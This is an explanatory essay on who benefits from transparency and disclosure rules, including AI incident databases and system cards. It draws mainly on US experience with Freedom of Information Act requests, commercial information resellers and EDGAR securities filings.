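# Who Benefits from Transparency Rules for AI

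## How disclosure rules work and what it means to benefit from one

Several governments now require companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) to disclose information such as accidents, test results, the sources of training data or the existence of a system. Legislators usually intend these rules to benefit the public, or independent experts acting on the public's behalf. Experience with older disclosure rules, from company accounts to food labels, suggests that other groups often benefit too.

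The three main forms of AI disclosure are incident databases, registers and published evaluations. An incident database records events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 9,001 incidents from three public databases with what companies tell their investors. A register is an official list of AI models or systems with a fixed set of facts about each. Published evaluations are the results of tests on a model. Developers usually release them in a system card, a document that covers the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

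Some rules require a company to inform only the government. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authorities, but not to the public. Other rules combine public documents with private reports to regulators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an EU code of practice as examples.

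Whether a report is confidential or published affects who can benefit from it. A confidential report helps outsiders only if the regulator acts on it, whereas journalists, rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers can all read a published one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours publication because it lets the media, civil society and academic researchers join governments in holding companies to account. But publication gives companies a motive to disclose less. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with security incidents involving AI agents, warns that worry about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. It contrasts this with European aviation, where the law makes some reports compulsory but also requires the removal of identifying details and protects the person reporting from punishment.

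### From report to response

The best-known account of how disclosure changes behaviour is Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil's work on "targeted transparency". *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) defines this as a government requirement that companies or agencies disclose information in a standard format to reduce a specific risk or improve a service. Freedom of information laws are broader, since they open up existing records as an end in itself.

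Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe a six-part "action cycle" that runs from the rule to the company's reaction. In simplified form it has four steps:

1. A discloser (the company or agency under the duty) reports the information.
2. A user (anyone who requests, reads or analyses it) finds the report and works out what it means.
3. Someone changes a decision, for instance about what to buy, where to invest or whom to inspect.
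4. The discloser notices the change and responds, if all goes well by reducing the risk.

The first step fails when the discloser does not know the facts or has reason to hide them. Few people are usually present when a medical error happens, and even the doctor may be unaware of it. With AI, someone must detect a harm and recognise it as an AI failure before anyone can report it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists these as the first two of six filters between a harm and a public database. Disclosers also make false statements when nobody checks. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration sampled foods in 1994 and found that 48% misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling.

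The difficulty at the second step is attention. Fung and colleagues argue that people use new information only if it is valuable to them, understandable, and available when and where they already make the decision. Surveys suggest that most patients ignore hospital report cards and keep asking their doctor and relatives. Much therefore depends on intermediaries, the journalists, analysts, watchdogs and firms that turn raw disclosures into something others can act on. Environmental groups did this when they made factories' toxic releases searchable by postal code. Shen and colleagues want rules on AI training data to be designed for intermediaries from the start, because a full account of a model's data would overwhelm an ordinary customer. But intermediaries also make mistakes. Journalists widely treated the pounds of chemicals a factory released as a measure of danger, and their headlines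 about the "worst polluters" encouraged managers to cut total weight instead of toxicity.

Even well-informed users may be unable to act on what they know. Warning labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because workers could not easily change jobs or working conditions. AI customers could face the same problem if every good model has been trained on copyrighted text, because those who object would have no good alternative.

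The last step fails when the discloser misreads its customers, cannot move quickly (a car takes three to four years to design) or finds a cheaper way to comply. Shen and colleagues report that after the US introduced rules on sesame as an allergen, more food companies listed it as an ingredient, because wrongly listing it was less likely to bring a penalty than wrongly omitting it. Fung and colleagues distinguish between a rule that has effects and one that is effective, meaning that it achieves its purpose. Nutrition labels meant to reduce heart disease have effects but are not effective if they lead shoppers to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat.

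Companies sometimes respond to a disclosure rule before anyone has read the disclosures. US manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution almost a year before the public saw any figures. A rule can therefore do good just because companies expect readers, and counting actual readers would miss this benefit.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen policies and concluded that the information disclosed was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. Its model of success was the hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles County began posting in their windows in 1998. A 2003 study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness.

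That result is now in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so admissions were already falling. The 2003 method also produced the same "effect" in Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, stand by their conclusion for California as a whole but concede that the fall is insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Those counties shared the outbreak, which makes them the fairer comparison. The earlier findings that inspection scores rose and diners favoured cleaner restaurants remain, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them,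 but there is no good evidence that fewer people fell ill.

Even for company accounts, the most heavily studied kind of disclosure, *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2015) found that researchers could seldom trace cause and effect from a rule, through what companies disclosed, to the economic result. It also found almost no evidence on whether such rules leave society better off overall.

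### Use and benefit

Counting who uses disclosed information is much easier than establishing who gains from it, and the two groups can differ widely. Suppose a product safety agency receives 100 requests for records in a year. Businesses send 75 of them, mostly to monitor suppliers and rivals. A journalist sends one, finds a series of battery fires in the records, and publishes the story. The manufacturer recalls the product, making thousands of people safer, most of whom have never heard of the request.

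A group's share of requests doesn't show its share of the benefit. Businesses made three quarters of the requests here, but they clearly didn't receive three quarters of the benefit. If the journalist had found nothing, businesses would still have made three quarters of the requests, but they would have received nearly all the benefit.

A beneficiary is anyone whom a disclosure leaves better off, whether or not they read it. In the US, mining injuries fell after mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to research cited in *Whose Risks Count?*. Miners benefited even though the usual readers of such filings are investors. A worker who looks up the chemicals in her workplace also learns something that would protect her colleagues. But she has no reason to count their gain when deciding whether to make the effort, as Fung, Graham and Weil point out in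 *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*. People therefore look up less than would be good for everyone, unless a union or another intermediary does it for them.

Corporations are often the heaviest users of the US Freedom of Information Act. In their *Introduction* to *Troubling Transparency*, a volume on the Act, Pozen and Schudson (2018) disagree about how much this matters. Michael Schudson holds that a law's importance depends on whether it advances its central purposes at reasonable cost, and not necessarily on who uses it most. David Pozen is more sceptical and argues that the request system strengthens opponents of regulation and distributes a public good regressively. Schudson's test seems right for judging a law as a whole. But who uses the law still matters when weighing its cost, because requesters pay only a small fraction of what their requests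 cost the government, so heavy commercial use amounts to a subsidy.

### New value and transfers between rivals

A gain to one party may be a loss to another. A company that learns of a competitor's plans from a filing and reaches the customer first may only have taken a sale that the competitor would have made. A recall, by contrast, creates a new benefit by preventing injuries.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) uses a small model to show how large private gains can be when the social gain is zero. Everyone in the model owns 100 units of corn today, plus a claim to 200 units next year if conditions are good or 80 if they are bad. A claim to one unit in a good year trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year trades for 0.5.

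One person secretly learns that next year will be good. That person sells 80 bad-year claims, which that person knows will be worthless, for 40 units of today's corn and uses the corn to buy 133.3 more good-year claims. The person will then have 333.3 units next year instead of 200. No extra corn has grown, so the gain comes entirely from the people on the other side of the trades. If everyone had heard the news together, prices would have moved at once and everyone would have kept what they had, so the community as a whole should pay nothing for the forecast.

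The answer changes once people can use the forecast to decide what to produce. Hirshleifer next lets each person give up one unit of today's corn to grow either 25 extra units for a good year or 24 for a bad one. At the original prices the bad-year crop is worth more (12 against 7.5), so everybody chooses it. A public forecast of a good year makes everyone switch to the good-year crop, the one that will be useful. If the forecast is secret, nobody switches, because the insider does better by still growing the bad-year crop and selling claims on it to people who do not know.

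Disclosed information creates value when it reaches someone who can do something useful with it, such as repair a fault or stop using a dangerous product. If it only helps one trader or company get ahead of another, it just moves money between them.

Real cases tend to mix the two. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) studied European rules that force companies above certain thresholds to publish their accounts. The rules reduced the number of companies that innovate and the average company's spending on innovation, but total spending in each industry did not fall. Breuer and colleagues found that competitors, suppliers and customers all learned from the accounts, and that larger companies learned most. Innovation appears to have moved to fewer, mostly larger companies. That looks more like a transfer than a loss, although total spending is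 a poor guide to whether customers got better products.

Many disclosure laws limit such transfers by letting companies ask regulators to withhold confidential business information, such as trade secrets, that competitors could profit from. This protection can hinder safety research, because the details a rival would like to copy may be the ones a safety researcher needs.

### The possible beneficiaries

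Eight groups can gain from an AI disclosure rule. Older rules show how.

- Disclosers. A company with good results to show can profit when everyone must show theirs. Many food companies came to favour compulsory nutrition labels, which helped them charge more for healthier products.
- Competitors. They can learn from a rival's disclosures or challenge false ones. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its pomegranate claims under a US federal statute that, as Shen and colleagues explain, gives this right to competitors and not to consumers.
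- Business customers and investors. Some large employers analyse hospital safety data and rank hospitals and doctors, and pension funds use company accounts to choose shares.
- The compliance industry, meaning firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services. Graham, in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, describes how accountants, auditors and rating agencies acquired an interest in the survival of US financial reporting. Such firms earn their fees even if nobody reads the result.
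- Litigants. A truthful summary of training data can supply evidence for a copyright or privacy suit, which is also a reason for developers to keep it vague.
- Regulators. US bank regulators consider disclosed lending data when they decide whether to approve a merger.
- Safety researchers. They can turn past failures into tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares 336 records of failures by AI agents with an existing test and finds that tests built only around attacks miss failures in which there was no attacker. The authors' employer sells security products for agents, so a single analysis can serve both research and sales.
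- The wider public. People gain from safer products and fairer services, usually without reading anything.

One rule can serve several of these groups. Since 1975 the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act has required US banks to publish data on their mortgage lending, now including applicants' race and income. Community groups used the data to press banks to lend more to minorities and in inner cities, and regulators used it to tighten enforcement. Banks used it to find new customers in neighbourhoods they had neglected. Fung and colleagues rate the law as highly effective.

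The burdens of disclosure are less widely spread. Disclosers pay to gather and publish the information, and they risk having rivals or critics use it against them. Fung, Graham and Weil argue in *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* that this imbalance shapes the rules, because a few companies with much at stake lobby harder than millions of people who each stand to gain a little. Rules tend to improve when some disclosers come to profit from them or when users organise. US labour unions have had to disclose their finances since 1959, and for decades neither condition held. Until 2000, a member who wanted a report had to visit a government reading room or order copies by mail, at fifteen dollars or more for a typical filing of well over a hundred pages, and few members asked for anything better.

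## Freedom of information requests in the United States

Since 1967 anyone has been able to ask a US federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The Freedom of Information Act, which Congress passed in 1966, gives this right to companies and foreigners as well as citizens. The agency has 20 working days to respond and must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. These include exemptions for national security, personal privacy and trade secrets. Requesters can challenge a refusal in court, where the judge is supposed to decide without deferring to the agency.

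Journalists' associations helped draft the law, and Congress expected reporters to be among its main users. *Inside FOIA, Inc.* (Kwoka 2016) cites a search of the legislative history that found only two mentions of commercial use. One member of Congress wanted the shipping industry to be able to look up certain government subsidies, and another thought a company might ask why it had lost a government contract.

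### Who makes the requests

Businesses were heavy users almost from the start. A Congressional Research Service survey in 1972 found that companies and law firms made nearly half of all requests, and in 1978 the government's audit office put their share at 58% of the requests it studied. The Coalition of Journalists for Open Government's *Frequent Filers* (2006) examined 6,439 requests that 17 departments and agencies received in September 2005, and classed 61% as commercial and 6% as coming from the media.

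Kwoka's *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) is the most detailed study of commercial use. Agencies keep logs of the requests they receive, and anyone can request the logs. Kwoka requested them from nearly two dozen agencies that had each reported more than 1,000 requests in fiscal 2013. Only six supplied complete data in a usable form, according to a review on the legal website Jotwell.

| Agency | Requests, fiscal 2013 | Commercial share |
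|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets | 12,091 | 69% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 10,167 | 75% |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 9,737 | 79% |
| Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces | 4,420 | 96% |
| Federal Trade Commission | 1,538 | about a third |
| National Institutes of Health | 1,198 | just over a third |

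Together, these figures show that nearly three quarters of the 39,151 requests were commercial. *Inside FOIA, Inc.* gives the FDA's share as 85% in one place and three quarters in another. The lower figure is correct, since Kwoka (2022) put it at 74.9% in later testimony on fees. The testimony also reports high commercial shares at other safety regulators, with 70% at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, 75% at the Consumer Product Safety Commission and 85% at the Mine Safety and Health Administration.

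Agencies classify requesters to set their fees, and the labels appear in the logs. Commercial requesters owe fees for searching, copying and reviewing records. Universities and news organisations owe only for copying. Everyone else owes for searching and copying, with the first two hours of searching and 100 pages free. Some labels are wrong, which hides commercial use. A company called SECProbes made about 12% of all requests to the SEC in 2013 and counted as news media, although Kwoka's research showed that it was a commercial user. Without it, only 309 news requests remained. The Coalition found that the Army labelled almost everyone "other", which lowered the fees that businesses paid.

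The choice of agencies matters more than the labels. Most of Kwoka's six agencies regulate companies or buy from them, and the six received only a small part of the more than 700,000 requests the government now receives each year. The Coalition left out three of the busiest agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, because over 90% of their requests came from people seeking their own records. A Justice Department official told the Coalition that 61% was "way too high" as an estimate for the whole government.

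Kwoka's later work supports him. Her testimony covers 577,892 requests to 60 agencies in fiscal 2016, nearly three quarters of the federal total. Individuals seeking their own files, or lawyers acting for them, made 67% of these requests. Businesses made 8% and news organisations about 2%, and Kwoka could not identify who made the other 23%. Even if every unidentified requester had been a business, businesses would have made less than a third of the requests.

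Businesses account for a larger share of requests in other counts. Max Galka, a data analyst, examined 229,000 requests to 85 agencies, which the Columbia Journalism Review described as the largest analysis of request logs up to then. He attributed 39% to businesses and 18% to lawyers. In *Tale of two requesters*, Wagner and Cuillier (2024) conclude from the various counts that commercial requesters probably make at least half of all requests. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Kwoka's figures, which cover far more requests. The figures differ partly because Kwoka treats an immigration lawyer who asks for a client's file as acting for an individual, while Galka puts lawyers in a separate group.

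The SEC's latest official figures show a smaller share of commercial requests than those for 2013, but its news media label is still unreliable. In fiscal 2025 the agency classed 40% of 13,254 requests as commercial and 24% as news media. Law Street Media's *Big Data and SEC FOIA Requests* found that the SEC counted Probes Reporter, which calls itself an independent investment research firm, as news media, and that the firm filed 1,368 requests in one six-month period. If the firm kept up that rate in 2025, it filed most of the year's "news" requests, and the true commercial share was about 60%.

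Businesses dominate requests to many agencies that regulate companies, while individuals dominate requests overall. Journalists are a small minority of requesters in both cases. They make a larger share of requests at a few agencies, including the office of the Secretary of Defense (30%) and the Secret Service (21%).

### What businesses want

Commercial requesters tend to ask for the same kinds of records. At the Defense Logistics Agency, the vast majority of requests are for summaries of companies' bids for government contracts. Commercial requesters often ask the FDA for 510(k)s, which are applications to market medical devices. According to Thompson's *A Topic Based Analysis Of FDA Responses To FOIA Requests*, a company can use a 510(k) to study a competitor and to plan its own route to approval.

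Buyers and investors use the Act to check what they are about to buy. The EPA estimates that 80% of its requests have each concerned a single property. Most came from consultants looking for environmental hazards before a commercial land sale. Firms that investigate takeover targets ask the SEC for thousands of investigation files a year. A reply that the agency has no records is often just as useful to them, because it suggests that the target is not in trouble. Hedge funds do similar research. Law Street Media's *How Hedge Funds Use FOIA to Stay Ahead of the Market* describes one that asked the FDA for nearly three years of inspection reports on two companies, a cancer drug developer and a contract manufacturer.

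Other requests help with legal disputes. Law firms made a fifth of all requests to the Federal Trade Commission in Kwoka's data. The Coalition found brokers requesting cockpit recordings from crashed airliners and information about asbestos on old Navy ships for clients. It also described a firm of "union avoidance consultants" that sent about 32 requests a month to the offices of the federal labour board and used the results in presentations to companies fighting unionisation.

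The benefit to society varies widely. A developer who learns that a site is contaminated can clean it up or build elsewhere, which protects the people who would have lived or worked there. A device maker that understands the approval process may bring a useful product to market sooner. A hedge fund that learns of a failed inspection before other investors is closer to the insider in Hirshleifer's model, who profits at other traders' expense.

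### How reselling works

Some companies request records only to sell them. In Kwoka's study, these information resellers were the most frequent requesters at the FDA, ahead of drug companies. Much of their FDA business was in Form 483s, the reports that inspectors issue after visiting a factory.

1. The reseller asks for one type of record in bulk. At the SEC, some requesters ask for confidential exhibits to company filings as soon as the order protecting them expires, typically after ten years.
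2. Agency staff find each record, remove anything exempt and send the rest, for a small fee or none.
3. The reseller puts the records into a searchable database.
4. Customers pay for access. FDAnews charged $997 a year for its collection of Form 483s, or $117 for a single form. Another firm, Day & Day, charged $1,800 a year for records of military contracts and purchasing.

Resellers also offer secrecy. Request logs are public, so a company that asks about a rival or a takeover target reveals its interest unless a reseller files the request. Merck, the drug company, made 373 requests to the FDA in the year Kwoka studied, and over 80% of them were about other people's requests. Wagner and Cuillier mention a service called FOIAengine that collects logs and sells the information in them to hedge funds, law firms and others.

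In 1986, the Justice Department complained that "data brokers" were drawing heavily on public resources for private gain. Twenty years later, the Coalition found that SEC Insight, a three-person firm, had 1,700 requests outstanding. The firm looked for signs that the SEC was investigating public companies and charged as much as $50,000 a year for its watch list.

Resellers are intermediaries that do useful work when they organise records an agency has left scattered. But unlike the environmental groups that publicised toxic releases, a reseller earns more if its customers cannot get the records free. A charge of $117 is trivial for a drug maker checking a supplier, but it may deter a patient or a local reporter. Kwoka adds that resellers strongly influence which records federal agencies release, since an agency usually releases only what someone has requested.

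### Who pays

The FDA spent $33,570,981 on freedom of information work in fiscal 2013. It collected $328,438 from commercial requesters, just under 1% of the cost, and charged nothing for over 40% of their requests.

The exact size of the subsidy is unknown because agencies don't record what each request costs. If commercial requests used staff time in proportion to their number, they cost about $25 million. They probably cost less, since finding one inspection report is easier than searching an official's emails. But even if they accounted for only a tenth of the FDA's spending on requests, businesses repaid about a tenth of that cost and taxpayers covered the rest.

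The fees are low largely because of the law. An agency may charge only for searching, copying and reviewing, and it must waive a fee that would cost as much to collect as it would bring in. If it misses its deadline, it generally cannot charge for searching. From fiscal 2021 to 2025, the SEC collected less than $8,000 a year in total fees, while annual costs ranged from $7.5 million to $14.2 million.

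### Who gains from the Act

Journalists make few requests, but some have led to important stories. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained letters closing government investigations into breaches of patients' privacy, and used them to show that officials seldom fined medical providers, even repeat offenders. Kwoka's *First-Person FOIA* (2018) gives this as an example of the law working as Congress intended. Wagner and Cuillier cite an estimate by James Hamilton that every dollar spent on journalism using public records brings society $287 in benefits, through lives saved and more efficient government. A return that high is more plausible for a successful investigation than for an average request.

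Individuals can also have a lot at stake. *First-Person FOIA* describes a man from El Salvador, identified as WM, who faced deportation from the United States. In April 2014 his lawyer requested his immigration file to prove that he had permission to stay. The government deported him before the file arrived in June. The file showed that officials had ended his protected status by mistake. People in his position use the Act because they often have no other way to see their own records, and Kwoka argues that they need a faster way.

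Commercial requests can also serve the public. Kwoka points out that both business uses mentioned in Congress were connected with oversight of government. A losing bidder that finds out how an agency awarded a contract may expose favouritism, even if it only wants to win the next one. Kwoka mainly objects that the Act is an inefficient way to supply businesses with routine records, and that journalists suffer as a result.

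*Returning FOIA to the Press*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws its evidence of harm to journalists largely from visits to agencies' offices and interviews with officials. Agencies have to publish statistics on how fast they respond, and the easiest way to improve their average is to get better at handling the most common type of request. US Citizenship and Immigration Services has about 250 people processing requests, most of whom handle only immigration files and have no training for anything else. At the big regulators, staff become quick at looking up single inspection reports or filings, while reporters' more unusual requests wait.

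The SEC's figures are consistent with this account. Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, its yearly average time ranged from 6 to 16 days for simple requests and from 47 to 697 days for complex ones. But complex requests would take longer even if no business used the Act. None of these studies measured how much faster journalists would get their records if the routine requests disappeared, and the Jotwell review calls the claim that businesses crowd out the media "more contested" than Kwoka's other findings.

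Wagner and Cuillier surveyed 330 people who had used federal, state or local records laws. They recruited respondents through a request service popular with journalists, through mailing lists and social media, and from official logs. They compared 69 for-profit requesters (businesses and lawyers) with 240 journalists, academics, private citizens and people from non-profit groups.

For-profit requesters reported getting what they asked for more often. Respondents rated their success on a five-point scale from "never" to "every time", and each step up the scale multiplied the odds that a respondent was a for-profit requester by 1.63, after controlling for the other answers. Businesses and lawyers were also more likely to sue over a refusal, while public-interest requesters were more likely to use the agency's own appeal process. The groups did not differ significantly in overall satisfaction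 or in complaints about delay and high fees.

The exemption for trade secrets caused more trouble for the public-interest group than for the businesses. It may be hindering researchers as well as competitors, but the two groups may also have asked for different things, since the survey did not compare people seeking the same records. A consultant who wants a standard report should succeed more often than a journalist who wants emails that could embarrass an official. The survey therefore doesn't show that agencies favour businesses. There is some evidence that agencies treat people differently by social standing. Cuillier (2026) describes a study in which officials sometimes looked up requesters online and were more likely to answer a university professor than a doorman or a cleaner.

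### Has transparency law drifted towards business?

In *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018), Pozen sees commercial use of the Act as part of a larger change in American politics. Pozen takes the term "ideological drift" from the legal scholar Jack Balkin. It describes an idea that starts out supporting one political side and later comes largely to support the other. One of Balkin's examples is the claim that the US constitution is "color-blind". This was a radical argument against racial segregation in 1896, but a century later conservatives were using it against affirmative action.

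Pozen argues that transparency has moved in a similar direction. Reformers in the early twentieth century, and again in the 1960s and 1970s, wanted openness to produce a stronger and fairer government that could stand up to big business. Today people more often use transparency to restrain government or replace other regulation.

Pozen argues that several features of the Freedom of Information Act contributed to this. Because anyone can use the Act, those with the most money, time and expertise use it most. It applies to federal agencies but not to private companies, so a company can study its regulator's files while keeping its own closed. Broad exemptions and deferential judges protect the security services, so agencies that deal with matters such as pollution and labour rights receive most of the scrutiny.

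Regulated companies can use freedom of information requests, and the threat of a lawsuit, to slow an agency down. As early as 1981, an official at the Consumer Product Safety Commission complained that the people "burying us" with requests were the ones the agency was considering action against. Political groups have also used this tactic against climate scientists and officials who enforce labour law. Pozen argues that each new openness rule achieves less than the last, because the government is already much more open than it was, and that the burden on agencies keeps growing.

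Kwoka's figures support the claim that businesses dominate requests at the large regulators. There is less evidence that these requests weaken regulation. It is mostly individual cases and officials' complaints, with no estimate of how many enforcement actions agencies delayed or dropped because of them. Whether the drift is harmful also depends partly on one's politics, since people who want a smaller government may welcome it.

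Kreimer (2018) gives the most direct reply to critics of the Freedom of Information Act in *The Ecology of Transparency Reloaded*. He argues that they judge the Act in isolation, when it works together with inspectors general, internal dissent, the press's right to publish and other checks. His cases come from the "war on terror" under President George W. Bush. News organisations and civil liberties groups obtained records that helped to reveal abuses, sometimes through requests that succeeded only in part or never reached a court. Those records drew on other sources of information and prompted further inquiries. A tally of requests, refusals and lawsuits would not capture most of these effects.

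Kreimer's cases are strong evidence against the charge that the Act leaves the security services untouched. They do not address Pozen's complaint about who benefits from requests to regulators, so Kreimer and Pozen could both be right. Kwoka took a middle position in her Jotwell review of an earlier article by Pozen. She wrote that she would have to "radically rethink" her defence of the Act but was not ready to give up on a system of requests.

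Pozen sees the strongest case for transparency where secrecy allows unchecked power to build up, and he names multinational companies, security agencies and the algorithms they use. He points to a South African law that lets people demand records from a private body when they need them to exercise or protect a right. Disclosure rules for AI companies would meet his objection that American law exposes only the state. But they would not by themselves change who has the money and expertise to use the information disclosed, and Pozen warns against relying on disclosure without other regulation.

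### Publishing records before anyone asks

Kwoka recommends proactive disclosure, in which an agency publishes records for everyone without waiting for a request. Each agency would study its logs, identify the types of record people routinely request, and put all records of those types in a free, searchable database. Businesses would get what they need, journalists would have shorter queues, and resellers could no longer charge for access alone. John Day of Day & Day told the *New York Times* that if the Defense Logistics Agency did this, "a good part of our business would go away". Kwoka does not propose restricting commercial requests, which she thinks would not solve the problem. A restriction would also be easy to evade, since businesses already use brokers to conceal their identities and agencies often mislabel commercial requesters.

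The EPA has gone furthest, with an online tool called MyProperty that lets anyone enter an address and print a report on whether the agency's databases hold records about the site. The agency says the results are identical to those from a formal request. In September 2016 the EPA added certificates that buyers need for their checks, and a senior official expected this to eliminate those requests altogether. *Inside FOIA, Inc.* appeared two months later, too early to measure the savings.

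Kwoka sees similar opportunities at the SEC. Its staff once proposed automatically posting confidential exhibits online when their protection expired, and officials told her the only obvious obstacle was a lack of resources. The agency could also let people check whether it has any investigation files on a company, which would eliminate thousands of requests that now end in a "no records" letter. The SEC's free database of company filings is a test of whether open access brings in a wider public or mainly saves professionals money.

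The FDA objects that publishing every Form 483 would mean reviewing three to four times as many as it does now. It issues between 10,000 and 12,000 a year, and Sarah Kotler, who runs its freedom of information programme, told Kwoka that only 25% to 35% are ever requested. In the year Kwoka studied, the FDA released 93% of the requested forms in full, but staff had to read every one to find the few that contained confidential information.

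A former government lawyer wrote in a comment on the Jotwell review of *FOIA, Inc.* that publishing a record saves work only to the extent that several people would otherwise have asked for it. Suppose people request 30% of the FDA's Form 483s and staff can reuse a review for later requests. Publishing every form would then save money only if the paperwork for all the requests about a typical requested form cost more than reviewing 2.3 forms. That may well be true for popular records, but the FDA would be doing extra work for the majority of Form 483s, which nobody requests.

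The FDA could avoid most of that work by posting each form online after reviewing it for the first requester. Forms that nobody requested would remain unpublished, so whoever asked first would still decide what everyone else could see. But later readers would not have to pay $117 for a form the agency had already cleared for release.

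## Company filings with the US securities regulator

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anyone can read them free on its EDGAR website. EDGAR already provides the kind of proactive disclosure that Kwoka recommends, and researchers have used it to study whether free publication gives everyone equal access.

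Before EDGAR, the public could read filings only at three libraries, in Washington, New York and Chicago. The SEC received about 700,000 paper filings a year and some went missing, according to *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure Dissemination on Information Asymmetry* (Gomez, 2020). The agency moved companies to electronic filing in ten groups between April 1993 and May 1996, which lets researchers compare companies already on EDGAR with those still filing on paper. At first, the public waited 24 to 48 hours for a filing unless they paid for a faster service, according to *EDGAR Dissemination* (2014), a post on a website for corporate lawyers.

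### What the server logs record

The SEC's servers log requests for documents, recording the date and time, the document and the requester's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015) cover January 2003 to June 2017 and May 2020 to June 2025. The agency no longer has data for the period between, and some files are lost or damaged.

The logs contain no names, but public registries list the organisations that own blocks of IP addresses. Crane, Crotty and Umar (2018), in *Do Hedge Funds Profit from Public Information?*, used these registries to find hedge funds in the logs. The SEC masks the last of the four numbers in each address, so they matched the first three. This still identifies a fund that owns all 256 addresses sharing those three numbers, as hedge funds often do. Someone reading at home stays anonymous because the registries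 show only their internet provider.

Counting readers is harder than identifying firms because computer programs make many of the requests, and researchers have to guess which ones. In *Using the EDGAR log file data set*, Ryans compared three methods of separating programs from people. The methods agreed on 96% of users, but their counts for sample annual reports differed by up to 27%. Counting repeat views by the same user could bias the totals by up to 36%.

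The logs also don't record what happens after a download. Du and Tang (2025) point out in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* that a data vendor may download a file once and serve hundreds of clients with it, while a single analyst may appear under several addresses. Researchers who filter out heavy users get traffic that looks more human, but they may also remove the intermediaries who pass the information on to others.

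### Who reads the filings

Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, examined logs of requests for company filings from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average public company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after the company filed it. Companies without publicly traded shares received a similar number of daily requests, which is odd if people were reading the reports to choose stocks. Loughran and McDonald conclude that investors generally don't research companies' businesses and finances.

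The logs don't fully support that conclusion, because they omit investors who read the report on a Bloomberg terminal or hear about it from an analyst. *Text analysis in financial disclosures* (2021), a review, cites research that linked EDGAR traffic to brokerage firms and found that analysts relied on the site for 26% of their estimate updates. One analyst may inform thousands of clients. The 28.4 figure is still good evidence that very few people go to the original document.

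Crane and colleagues studied 557 hedge funds and found that about two thirds opened at least one company filing in a typical month. The median was four filings a month, but Renaissance Technologies downloaded over three million reports of insiders' share trades in a single month in late 2011.

In the month after opening a filing, funds earned returns about 1.5 percentage points higher, at an annual rate, than funds that had opened none. This comparison adjusts for market movements and other known sources of return. Better funds may simply read more, so Crane and colleagues also compared each fund with itself over time, which reduced the difference to 0.94 points. A fund may also open a company's filings because it already has a promising idea about that company, so the study can't prove that reading caused the profits. But the relationship was strong for new and old filings and weak for those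 of intermediate age, a pattern that would be hard to explain if the funds were only collecting documents for their records.

The 2018 draft attributed the profits mainly to funds combining filings with private information, and found little evidence that they came from special skill at processing filings. The published version, *Hedge Funds and Public Information Acquisition*, gives more weight to skill. It reports that funds did better if they downloaded filings in bulk, specialised in certain types of filing or read them immediately. Under either explanation, investors with resources that most people lack have the advantage.

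One institutional investor told Crane and colleagues that it had used the logs themselves to develop trading strategies, much as Merck asked the FDA about other people's requests.

### A head start for paying subscribers

For years the SEC also distributed filings through a paid feed run by a contractor. A subscription cost about $31,600 a year, according to an archived SEC page, *EDGAR Dissemination System*. In *Run EDGAR Run*, first circulated in 2014, Rogers, Skinner and Zechman (2017) examined the forms on which company insiders report their share trades. They found that most of the forms reached subscribers before they appeared on the public website, and that share prices and trading volumes began to react about 30 seconds before the public could see them.

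Half a minute is plenty of time for a computer to trade, though it makes no difference to someone who reads a filing at leisure. Like the insider's profit in Hirshleifer's model, the subscribers' gains came almost entirely from other traders.

The advantage shrank as soon as newspapers reported it. *More on "EDGAR Dissemination"* (2014) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that the average delay fell from 35 seconds on a Tuesday to 2.5 seconds that Friday. The SEC investigated and agreed to end the advantage. A later SEC guide for subscribers says that filings go out on the paid feed after they appear on the public site.

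### The cost of understanding a filing

The SEC could end the head start by changing the order in which it released filings, but it has no similarly simple way to address differences in people's ability to interpret them. Gomez uses a framework from accounting research that divides the work of using a disclosure into three parts: finding out that it exists (awareness), extracting the relevant facts (acquisition), and working out what those facts imply for a decision (integration). EDGAR made the first two much easier, but an annual report still takes hours to read and some training to understand.

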